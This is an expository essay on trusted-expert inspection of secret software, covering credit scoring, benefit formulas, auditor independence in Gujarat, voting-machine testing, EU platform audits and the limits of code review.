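# Trusted-expert inspection of opaque software

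## What trusted-expert inspection is and what it assumes

Trusted-expert inspection is a way of overseeing a program that its owner will not publish. The owner lets one person or body inspect it, usually under a duty of secrecy, and everyone else relies on what they report. Versions exist for voting machines, telecom equipment, breath tests, DNA software, cars and, more recently, AI models.

Trusted-expert inspection is meant for problems like one that arose in Austria over a phone contract. A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that scores people's creditworthiness automatically, had rated her too low. She asked Dun & Bradstreet for her score, and Langenbucher and Bauer report in *Explaining Credit Scores* that the one she received was excellent. The operator had presumably received a different score or interpreted the same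 one differently, but she could not find out which because Dun & Bradstreet refused to give details, citing trade secrets.

The administrative court in Vienna thought she should get much more information. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, lists what the court wanted disclosed: the data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The court also wanted the scores other people had received under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Those scores would be some evidence that the formula on paper was the formula in use.

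In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in terms she can follow, and that merely handing her an algorithm is not enough (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to a court or a supervisory authority, which decides how much she may see. An Austrian court has since narrowed what people can demand for themselves. In June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, it held that the macroeconomic statistics a credit bureau feeds into its algorithm are not personal data on their own, and it overturned an order to hand them over.

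Such an arrangement has three parties. The owner is the company or agency that controls the program and grants or refuses access to it, in this case Dun & Bradstreet. The inspector is the person or body that examines a program others are not allowed to see, in this case the court, helped by an information technology expert it appointed. The relying party is anyone who has to take the inspector's word. Here that is the customer and, to a lesser extent, the court itself, because judges who cannot read a scoring model depend on their expert.

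Regulators discuss much of this under the name "algorithm audit". The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four British regulators, uses "audit" for anything from checking a company's governance documents to testing a system's outputs to inspecting its inner workings. Trusted-expert inspection includes the last two but not a review of documents alone. The regulators argue for audits because a system's owner knows far more about it than its customers or regulator do, and a specialist can examine it and pass on what they need to know. In one of their examples, Australia's competition regulator inspected the hotel site Trivago's algorithms and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Travellers could not have learned the reason for the ranking by comparing prices.

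### Reading a program and running it

A lender might use a program with a single rule: refuse anyone with a monthly income under €1,500 and accept everyone else. A programmer writes that rule in a programming language, and the text is the program's source code. Another program, the compiler, translates the source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that hardly anyone can read. The computer runs the binary, not the source code. "Build" means both the translation and the resulting file.

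A hash is a short string of characters that anyone can compute from a file. If the programmer changes 1,500 to 1,501 and builds again, the new binary will in practice have a different hash, so two people can check whether they have the same file by comparing hashes. They can't tell from the hash whether the rule is good.

An inspector can read the program without running it, which is called static analysis, or run it, which is called dynamic testing. In static analysis, the inspector looks for the line containing the €1,500 threshold. In dynamic testing, the inspector submits one application with an income of €1,499 and another with €1,500 and compares the answers. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law-review article that much of the later debate takes as its starting point, notes that the two methods work well together. If an inspector can see from the code that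 the program treats all incomes below the threshold alike, a single test shows how it treats all of them. Without the code, a tester who tries €1,200 and €1,400 learns only how the program treats those two incomes.

An inspector with black-box access may only submit inputs and see outputs, while one with white-box access may see the internals. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whom staff assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. The employee who filled in his form ticked "yes" on a question when the correct answer was "no". Because the weight of each question is secret, an outsider would ordinarily be unable to tell whether the error had changed the score. An inspector with black-box access could have found out by scoring the form twice, once with each answer. White-box access would have let an inspector look up the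 question's weight and so learn how the same error would affect anyone's score.

White-box access matters most when a program contains something that nobody would think to test. Suppose the imaginary lender's program also accepts any application with one particular eight-digit customer number, whatever the income. That exception is one line of the source code, where an inspector with white-box access can read it. A black-box tester who tries 10,000 of the 100 million possible numbers at random has one chance in 10,000 of hitting it.

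As Kroll and colleagues point out, the source code of a program that learns from data contains the learning method but not the decision rule it learned. That rule is in the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine what it does. White-box access to an AI model therefore means access to its weights and the internal activity they produce, and source code alone gives an inspector very little.

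### Between secrecy and publication

If nobody inspects a secret program, its errors can last until someone sues. Around 2011 Idaho began using a new formula to set how much money severely disabled people received for home care, and some people's funds fell by as much as 42 percent. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports that the state declined to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2012, and the lawsuit revealed that the state had started with deeply flawed data, thrown most of it away and built the formula on the rest.

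The Houston school district rated its teachers with software owned by a private company, SAS. The software estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and the district could end a teacher's contract over a low rating. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS withheld its code from both the teachers and the district, and the district neither checked the scores nor hired anyone to check them. A teacher with an index of −2.01 fell into the lowest category and one with −1.99 did not, so a very small error could have led to a teacher losing their job.

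Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing everything, the obvious remedy for opaque software, can do harm. Tax authorities choose returns to audit by looking for signs that accompanied evasion in earlier audits, and if they published those signs, evaders would stop displaying them. A lender that published its underwriting formula would lose a legitimate trade secret. A full account of how a program reached its decisions may also include people's medical or financial data, which the law sometimes forbids the owner to release.

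The argument that secrecy prevents gaming is slightly awkward for owners, because a strong case for secrecy on this ground may mean that their program measures the wrong things. Kroll and colleagues observe that people will change what a program measures when the better treatment is worth the trouble. People are far more likely to do this when the measures are weak and easily changed than when the program uses something like annual income.

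Kroll and colleagues also object that publication often fails to tell people what they want to know, even where it does no harm, because code is hard to analyse. The Heartbleed flaw, a common programming error that put most internet users at risk, remained for two years in code that anyone could read, and the best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it. Analysis is also limited in theory, since by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property. What a program does may also depend on things outside its code, such as the time of day or the version of other software it calls.

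Random choices create a different problem because nobody can replay them. Suppose an agency allots visas by lottery and publishes the lottery's code. A reader can confirm that a single run would be fair, but can't tell whether the agency ran the program forty times and announced the result it liked best, since a single fair run could also have produced that result.

Some systems also change after disclosure. Engineers keep adjusting search rankings and spam filters because people adapt to them, and a model that learns from each decision will have changed by the time anyone reads the disclosed version. Finally, the rule that the owner disclosed may not be the rule that the owner used. A traveller pulled aside by airport staff can read the whole selection rule and still wonder whether an official acted on a whim. Logs provide limited assurance because whoever keeps them can rewrite them. In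 a shorter version of the argument, Kroll and colleagues write that it is "very hard to tell which software is actually running".

An inspector under a duty of secrecy avoids nearly all the harms of publication. For example, the inspector can read the signs a tax authority uses to detect evasion without tipping off evaders. But the reasons publication falls short apply almost unchanged to private inspection. An expert working in secret finds the code as hard to read as the public would and has fewer colleagues to ask, and the lottery still can't be replayed. The inspector may get more material, since an owner who would never publish its logs or its customers' records might show them to one person.

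The relying party cannot repeat a confidential inspection. Anyone who doubts a claim about published code can check the code, but only the inspector sees the evidence from a confidential inspection, and everyone else has to rely on the inspector's report. Kroll and colleagues distinguish evidence that persuades only the system's operator, evidence that persuades a designated authority, and evidence that persuades the public, and they prefer the public kind wherever the owner can safely release it. Their remedy is to design systems from the start so that owners can prove facts about secret programs cryptographically.

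Lawyers and forensic scientists have worked out several compromises of this type for software that produces evidence in criminal trials. The forensic-statistics centre CSAFE mentions placing the source code in escrow, as some states have done with voting technology, and showing it to the defence under a protective order. Another suggestion is for the code's producer to run tests designed by the defence, which gives the defence indirect black-box access.

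Langenbucher and Bauer argue for an inspector in credit scoring. The EU court would let a company explain a score by showing how a change in the customer's data would have changed the result. Many such explanations are possible for any one score. If only the company has the model, it can pick the ones that make it look good, and nobody outside could detect the selection. Langenbucher and Bauer conclude that a neutral body, probably a public one, should be able to view the model and write the explanations itself.

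Not everyone accepts the compromise. In the Houston case, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote that when a public agency makes high-stakes employment decisions using secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to drop the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The court was deciding only whether the teachers' claim could go forward, but its reasoning bears on inspection generally. It held that due process requires that the teachers be able to test the accuracy of their scores on their own behalf, and inspection by an expert of the district's choosing would probably not meet that requirement.

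People also disagree about whether expert assurance is the right goal. Richard Eppink, legal director of the Idaho civil liberties branch, holds that a care formula isn't working if the people it applies to can't understand it. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the system that Arkansas adopted for the same purpose, disagrees. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told the reporter in the article that IHPI excerpts, and at some point "you're going to have to trust me". The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes come out clean, but a patient whose hours of care are cut has no independent way to know the right number.

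Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, bed-ridden and living with advanced dementia, received 46 hours of home care a week in Arkansas until the state's new system cut them to 35. Her lawyers' account, Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), reports that during the trial Fries himself found that the state's software was faulty and had put her in a less severe category than the one where she belonged. Even if everything Fries claims for the design is true, she would still have lost those eleven hours, because the state's software did not implement the design correctly.

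### The six premises

When an expert examines a program and reports that it is sound, a relying party will want to conclude that the program's decisions are sound too. That conclusion depends on six premises.

1. **Honesty.** The inspector reports what the inspection found.
2. **Competence.** The inspector is able to find the faults that matter.
3. **Access.** The owner shows the inspector enough to find them.
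4. **Reporting.** The inspector can tell the relying party what matters.
5. **Build.** The deployed program, meaning the one that makes the real decisions with its settings and data, came from the source code that the inspector examined.
6. **Constancy.** The deployed program stays the same afterwards, and it behaves in use as it did under examination.

Version identity means that the inspected program and the deployed program are the same. The build premise establishes it at the start, and constancy preserves it.

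Trusting an inspector's honesty means trusting them not to mislead by omission, as well as not to lie. Langenbucher and Bauer's worry about flattering explanations applies to inspectors as much as to companies, because whoever holds the model chooses what to mention. On competence, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found that auditors outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation can enter the market with no check on their quality, and that without agreed standards an audit amounts to advice rather than assurance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* points out that many regulators have never had to inspect an algorithm and may lack both the legal powers and the staff to do so.

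The Houston case shows how much access an expert can need. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores, partly because the software compared teachers with one another. A mistake in one teacher's data could therefore shift everyone's score, and checking a single score required the data behind all of them. The Austrian case concerns the reporting premise, since the court may see the whole formula and then tell the customer only part of it. Ethel Jacobs's case concerns the build premise. The constancy premise failed in the cars that Kroll and colleagues mention, whose control computers detected an emissions test and reconfigured the engine to pass it.

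An adverse verdict needs much less than a favourable one. If an inspector can demonstrate a fault, it hardly matters that a better inspector with fuller access might have found more. The Australian regulator did not have to understand everything about Trivago's system to establish that commissions affected the ranking. A favourable verdict is a claim that something is absent, so the relying party needs the inspector to have been competent enough and to have seen enough, and all six premises have to hold.

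Some arithmetic shows what this does to confidence. The numbers are an illustration and come from no measurement. Suppose each premise is 90% likely to hold, given that the ones before it hold. The probability that all six do is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

If six independent premises each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 53%. To be 90% sure of all six, the relying party would need to be about 98.3% sure of each one. Making one premise certain and leaving the rest at 90% raises the combined probability only to 59%.

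The 53% is the probability that the chain holds, not that the program is sound, since a program can be sound even if its inspector was incompetent. Suppose the relying party initially thought the program was 70% likely to be sound, and that a broken chain leaves that opinion unchanged. If the 53% applies after the favourable report is in, the new probability that the program is sound is 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.70, or about 86%, up from 70%. But 33 of those 86 points come from what the relying party already believed about the owner, so a relying party who began with no trust in the owner would end up at 53%.

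These figures suit an owner who is at worst careless. An owner who means to deceive has to break only one premise and can choose which, so the strength of the weakest premise matters far more than the average strength of all six. The owner also partly controls several of the premises, because the owner makes the build, sets the access, and often appoints the inspector.

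## Independence: who chooses, pays and checks the inspector

The phrase "trusted expert" doesn't specify who must trust the expert. A program's owner wants an inspector who will keep its secrets, while the people affected by the program want one who will tell them what is wrong with it. One person may not satisfy both. If the Houston school district had hired a consultant to check its teacher ratings, SAS might have been happy to let the consultant inspect its software, but the teachers would have had little reason to trust someone their employer had picked.

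Opposed parties may have no expert they both trust. Suppose a governing party and an opposition disagree about the program that counts votes. The governing party trusts only three computer scientists to inspect it, and the opposition trusts only two others. A court can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did, but this resolves the disagreement only if both parties trust the court.

### Judging an expert without being one

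A relying party who can't judge the program has to judge the inspector. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked when a layperson can have good reason to believe one expert over a rival without becoming an expert. Goldman disagrees with another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had described such reliance as necessarily blind. Goldman thinks a layperson can go on five things: the arguments the experts give, the number of other experts who agree, other experts' ratings of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

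A layperson cannot tell whether most of what an expert says in an argument is true. Goldman calls such statements esoteric. But a layperson watching a debate can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, which is some evidence that the first knows more. A smooth manner is poor evidence, since coaching can produce it. Confidential inspections provide little evidence from debate, because the relying party usually receives a conclusion with few of the reasons and nobody argues the other side.

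Agreement among experts helps only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds on a claim, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let H be the claim that a program is sound, and let X and Y stand for approval by two inspectors. If both approve, the relying party should multiply the odds on H by

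[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first fraction compares how often inspector X approves sound programs with how often X approves faulty ones. The second makes the same comparison for Y, among programs that X has already approved. If Y approves everything X approves, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and Y's approval adds no evidence that the program is sound. The second fraction is also 1 if Y approves only 40% of the sound programs that X approved and 40% of the faulty ones.

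As an invented example, suppose each inspector approves 95% of sound programs and 30% of faulty ones, and the relying party starts out 70% sure that the program is sound. One approval raises that to 88%. A second, independent approval raises it to 96%, but a second approval from an inspector who just copies the first one's verdict leaves it at 88%.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion can be worth something in at least one case. The calculation above treats X's reliability as known, but a relying party who knows nothing about X might learn something from Y's choice to defer to X, since Y knows the field.

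Goldman treats ratings and credentials as another form of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have mastered its methods and accept what it regards as the basic facts. A software laboratory's accreditation is therefore evidence that it knows the accepted tests, but much weaker evidence that those tests are good or that the laboratory would fail a paying customer's software.

An inspector's interests are often the easiest thing for a layperson to find out, even when the code is secret, because who paid the inspector is rarely a trade secret. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's conclusions, because companies may choose to sponsor research on the drugs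 they expect to do well. But a reader who knows only that a drug company sponsored a study still has good reason to discount a favourable result.

Track records may be the best evidence of the five, according to Goldman, because esoteric claims can become checkable later. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will have an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check the astronomers' prediction by looking. If an inspector approves a program in March and it miscalculates people's benefits in September, everyone learns something about the inspector. The absence of scandals is much weaker evidence, because many software faults never come to light. An inspector's record of faults found is more useful, if the owner lets someone publish it.

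A legislator or regulator can make Goldman's novice/expert problem easier in advance by deciding who picks the inspector and who pays. A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues for giving up the problem altogether, but someone who has to decide whether to trust an inspector's report can hardly do that.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who pays

In many inspection markets, the inspected party chooses and pays the inspector. The manufacturers of American voting machines pay the laboratories that test them, and Huawei owned the centre that examined its telecom equipment for the British government. An inspector who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient, and a reputation for leniency attracts other clients. If everyone expects a favourable report anyway, inspectors compete on price, and they can cut their costs most by skipping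 the inspection.

The best evidence on how much an inspector's independence matters comes from audits of factory pollution. From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the plant chose and paid. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

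Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

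The old system produced many false readings. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors in the unreformed group reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. When engineers measured the same plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit and only 19% fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

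The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, with auditors in the reformed group placing 39% of their soot and dust readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

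Plants in the reformed group responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the unreformed group. A few extremely dirty plants in the unreformed group account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they give reasons for thinking those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, and in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

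Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show which part caused the results. They report that auditors' pollution readings jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because rechecking does little if a firm can still win customers by being lenient, and auditors would take higher fees without reporting more accurately if nobody rechecked their work. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

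### From chimneys to source code

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, but they believe the underlying conflict of interest exists in all third-party audit markets. Their findings about incentives probably apply to software too, because they don't depend on anything specific to pollution. The auditors in Gujarat were trained professionals who risked losing their certification, and the same firms behaved differently when the payment rules changed.

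The rechecks are harder to apply to software. If two engineers measure the same chimney a week apart, their numbers should be similar, so a large gap suggests that someone cheated. But honest experts who read the same 100,000 lines of code may well find different faults. An inspector who missed a fault that a second inspector found may have been dishonest, careless or just unlucky, and docking the first inspector's pay would punish bad luck as well as dishonesty and carelessness.

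Claims about a program's specific behaviour are easier to recheck than pollution readings. A chimney's output varies from day to day, but a second inspector can examine exactly the same file as the first and confirm the match by comparing hashes. If an inspector reports having run 1,000 test applications through the imaginary lender's program, a second inspector can run the same 1,000 and should get identical answers, unless the program makes random choices. This would expose an inspector who invented the results. Only the judgement that the program contains no serious fault cannot be rechecked so simply.

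The markets also differ in size. Forty-two audit firms took part in Gujarat's first year, and any of them could audit almost any plant. Few firms can inspect a voting system or a large AI model, and each may need months to learn the system. In such settings, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Also, honest reports reduced pollution because a regulator acted on them. An honest report about a program would change much less if nobody with power over the program's owner read it.

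### Laboratories that voting-machine makers pay

Voting-machine testing in the United States has resembled Gujarat's original system. The Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, accredits the laboratories under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, but the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that tests its machines.

Ciber, whose laboratory had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, failed to get interim accreditation in 2006. The *New York Times* reported the following January that federal officials had found Ciber was not following its own quality-control procedures and could not document that it was carrying out all the required tests. Voters had used the machines in the November elections without knowing this. Missing records are less damning than invented readings, and they don't show that the manufacturers' money was to blame. But the laboratory's customers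 were the manufacturers, who, unlike the voters, had no reason to complain if it skipped tests.

In 2007 Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey introduced a bill that would have made two of the changes Duflo and colleagues later tested. Manufacturers would have paid into an escrow account run by the commission, which would have picked an accredited laboratory at random. The bill did not become law. It would have faced a shortage of laboratories, since only two were accredited in the early 2020s. Choosing at random between two laboratories still removes the reward for leniency, but a regulator with only two can't easily threaten to drop one.

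### Yearly audits of online platforms

The European Union runs the largest current experiment with inspectors paid by the owner. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they comply with the act. The law forbids fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one platform, a looser limit than Gujarat's three. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so the audit requirement will extend to a leading AI system.

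Compact (2026), a magazine published by KPMG, which is itself one of the auditors, reports that every audit in the first round in 2024 except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, and that 19 platforms received negative opinions in the second round. However, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), which reviews all nineteen first-round reports, found that only one platform, X, had received a negative opinion on the act's most important duties. These are to identify and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to children or to elections.

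EY declined to reach a conclusion on fourteen provisions in its audit of Facebook, saying that the Commission was investigating them and might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for this and points out that an audit would be most useful for these provisions. The auditors of four platforms gave no opinion on systemic risks for the same reason. They were following guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG all belong. By Goldman's reasoning, the firms' agreement that they should withhold an opinion counts as roughly one view. The group also had an interest in the answer, because an auditor whose conclusion later conflicted with the Commission's could face legal trouble.

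The platforms also influenced the standards that auditors applied. EY agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to interpret the law, so it cited the company's own definition where the act was vague. The act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Holznagel reports that Facebook defines this as seven or more infringements in a year, and that it then blocks the user for 24 hours. Even an auditor who applies such a standard honestly may tell the public little about whether Facebook obeys the law.

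The audits went no deeper on algorithms. EY inspected YouTube's documentation and code and confirmed that the main factors in its recommendations matched those YouTube had published, but EY's report disclaims any assurance about how the algorithms are designed or operate. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), which examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, also found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. It attributes this to techniques borrowed from financial auditing, which check whether documented controls exist at a particular moment.

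FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, by contrast reached negative conclusions on systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating X. It found, for example, that X could not produce the separate assessment it claimed to have made of the risks from its use of data. X cited the investigation in declining to carry out FTI's recommendations on its systemic-risk duties, and for the second round it hired BDO, another member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the provisions under investigation. Albert sees the switch as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one.

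X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and the law allowed it to. But the incentive for other audit firms is much the same whatever X's motive, because they could all see that the harshest auditor of the first round had lost its client. The newest round provides some evidence on the other side. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, and that its auditor, FTI, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. So an owner's money doesn't guarantee a friendly report, at least from a firm that is willing to lose clients.

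### Remedies and what they cost

Solarova and colleagues write that discussions of the EU audits have overlooked several remedies, including rotating auditors, state-funded auditors and adversarial audits. Rotation alone looks weak, because Gujarat already had it. Random assignment is stronger, because inspectors can't win business by being lenient if nobody chooses them. But the owner has to show secrets to a stranger, and the inspection may be worse, because a lottery may send a database expert to inspect a neural network.

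When inspectors are paid with public money, the owner doesn't control their income. The money needn't come from taxpayers, since a regulator can charge every owner a fee and pay inspectors from the pool. Some inspectors go further and take no money from owners in any form. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses payment from the companies it evaluates. Public funding helps less when the state owns the program, as it did in Idaho and Arkansas, because the state is then paying for the inspection of its own program.

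Inspectors paid by the state can also be dishonest. Ron Harris checked the software in gambling machines for the Nevada Gaming Control Board, the state agency that polices casinos. No casino or manufacturer had chosen or paid him, but he rigged machines he was supposed to be checking, and in 1998 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison. He came under suspicion only after an accomplice won a large jackpot in New Jersey. Limiting the owner's influence over the inspector would not have stopped Harris, because he was acting for his own gain.

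Re-inspecting a sample of each inspector's work addresses both problems. If an inspector files ten false reports and a second inspector rechecks a random 20% of all reports, the chance that the second inspector rechecks at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For software, the chance of exposure is lower because the second inspector may miss the fault too. If the second inspector finds it half the time, each false report has a 10% chance of exposure, and the chance of exposing at least one of the ten falls to about 65%. Sampling also needs many inspections. If a company releases four programs a year, a 20% recheck rate leaves a 41% chance that nobody rechecks any of them that year, so the regulator would do better to recheck them all.

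When the parties share no trusted expert, each can name its own. This means at least two fees, and the owner has to trust a second person, chosen by its opponent, with its secrets. In return, the relying party gets evidence that a single neutral inspector can't easily match. Suppose the owner's inspector approves 98% of sound programs and 60% of faulty ones, while the opponent's, who is looking for faults, approves 70% of sound programs and 10% of faulty ones. If the relying party starts out 70% sure that the program is sound, approval by the owner's inspector raises that to 79%, while approval by the opponent's raises it to 94%. Criticism is likewise more convincing when it comes from the owner's side, so FTI's findings against X, its own client, deserve more weight than the same findings from a campaign group.

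Rival inspectors will often disagree, and the relying party then faces Goldman's problem again. But some disagreements about software are easy to settle with a demonstration that a layperson can follow. If the opponent's inspector says that the lender's program accepts anyone with a particular customer number, a judge can ask to see it happen. No demonstration can prove that the program has no such exception, so a judge assessing that claim still has to decide which expert to believe. A poor opponent may also be unable to hire an expert, so using rival inspectors works best when the court or the owner pays for both and each side still chooses its own.

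## Competence: what an expert can find by examining a program

An honest inspector who reads an entire program can still miss a fault in it. Kroll and colleagues call inspecting source code "a very limited way of predicting how a computer program will behave". An inspector's chance of finding a fault depends a lot on the size of the program and on whether somebody meant to hide the fault.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

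Part of the limit is mathematical. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, is about what programs do rather than how their text reads. A simple search can show whether the text of the imaginary lender's program contains the number 1,500, but whether the program ever accepts an applicant earning under €1,500 is a question about its behaviour. Rice showed that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

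The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the lender's rule, which could tell whether any program ever accepts an applicant earning under €1,500. To find out whether some program A stops, they could write a new program that runs A and then accepts everyone. The new program accepts low earners if A stops and accepts nobody if A runs forever. Applying the checker to the new program would therefore reveal whether A stops. This would work for any A, which contradicts Turing's result.

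Nobody can build a universal checker, but people can still establish facts about particular programs. The lender's program has only one rule, and anyone who reads it can prove that it refuses low earners. Automatic checkers are also possible if they are allowed to reject some safe programs. Such a checker passes only programs it can prove safe, so it never passes an unsafe one. If a safe program is rejected, its owner can rewrite it in a simpler form or attach a proof for the checker to verify. This moves much of the work from the inspector to the owner, so it suits owners who want their programs to be easy to inspect.

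Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a program running on a real computer, which has a fixed amount of memory, because a checker could in principle go through all the program's possible states. In practice, this would take too long even for a program that uses very little memory. A program that stores only 100 bits of information has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. A checker that examined a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

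### How often reviewers find a known flaw

To measure reviewers' accuracy, researchers need a program whose flaws they already know. David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and several colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known security flaws of three common types, and no developer found them all. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

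These results suggest that a relying party will have trouble choosing a good inspector. A layperson would ask early on about years of experience, which may reveal little about competence. An inspector who raises few false alarms may be careful or may just report little.

Reviewers do far better if someone tells them what to look for. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 developers reviewed code with two security flaws. One was the use of MD5 to protect passwords, a method that experts have long considered broken. Of the 33 developers who received no security instructions, 21% noticed this, compared with about 62% of the 117 who received them. For the other flaw, the share rose from 3% to about 46%. But even a specific warning doesn't help everyone. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 60 of 146 developers couldn't find a flaw in how a program checked its input, even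 after the researchers told them it existed.

Hack-a-Vote, an exercise in a graduate course at Rice University, tested reviewers against deliberate sabotage. Students worked in pairs and had two weeks to rig a voting program of about 2,000 lines. One pair gave extra votes to a party, but only on voting terminals numbered above two, because they assumed testers would set up at most two. Another pair's code did nothing until voters had cast a certain number of votes. A third pair made the program confuse two candidates if one's name began with the other's full name, so that one received both candidates' votes and the other vanished from the results.

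Each pair then had a week to inspect two other pairs' programs, without comparing them directly to the original. Two pairs inspected each program. Every hack except one was found by at least one of the two pairs, and about two thirds were found by both. Sometimes the inspectors noticed suspicious code but didn't work out what it did, as happened with the confused candidates.

This is a good result for part-time inspectors, but they had unusual advantages. They already knew the honest version of the program, which was short and clearly written. The software in Diebold's voting machines, which many American voters used at the time, had more than 50,000 lines. An employee of a company that had reviewed Diebold's code said that malicious code would be easy to hide there and would have a 99.9% chance of going undetected. That figure is an opinion rather than a measurement. If it were right, it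 would take almost 700 independent reviewers to have an even chance of finding the malicious code.

Wagner and Ka-Ping Yee, also of Berkeley, gave expert reviewers even more help in finding a bug they had inserted into Pvote, a voting program that Yee had designed to be easy to verify. According to Wagner's account in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), the reviewers knew that at least one bug lay within a particular 100 lines, and they had a document containing a detailed argument that the original program was secure. The usual test before an election, in which officials cast some votes for each candidate and check the totals, would not catch the bug.

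In the exercise, Yee and Wagner warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. But to save time, they promised truthful answers only to factual questions that the reviewers could in principle have checked mechanically or with an independent source. An inspector of a real program gets no such promise and has to check those facts.

### Adding reviewers

If one reviewer often misses a flaw, the obvious remedy is to hire several. Suppose that each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, and that their successes are independent. The chance that five reviewers all miss it is

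0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

Five reviewers therefore find the flaw about 83% of the time. But if a program has seven flaws, the chance that they find all seven is 0.83⁷, or about 28%. Raising that chance to 90% would take twelve reviewers.

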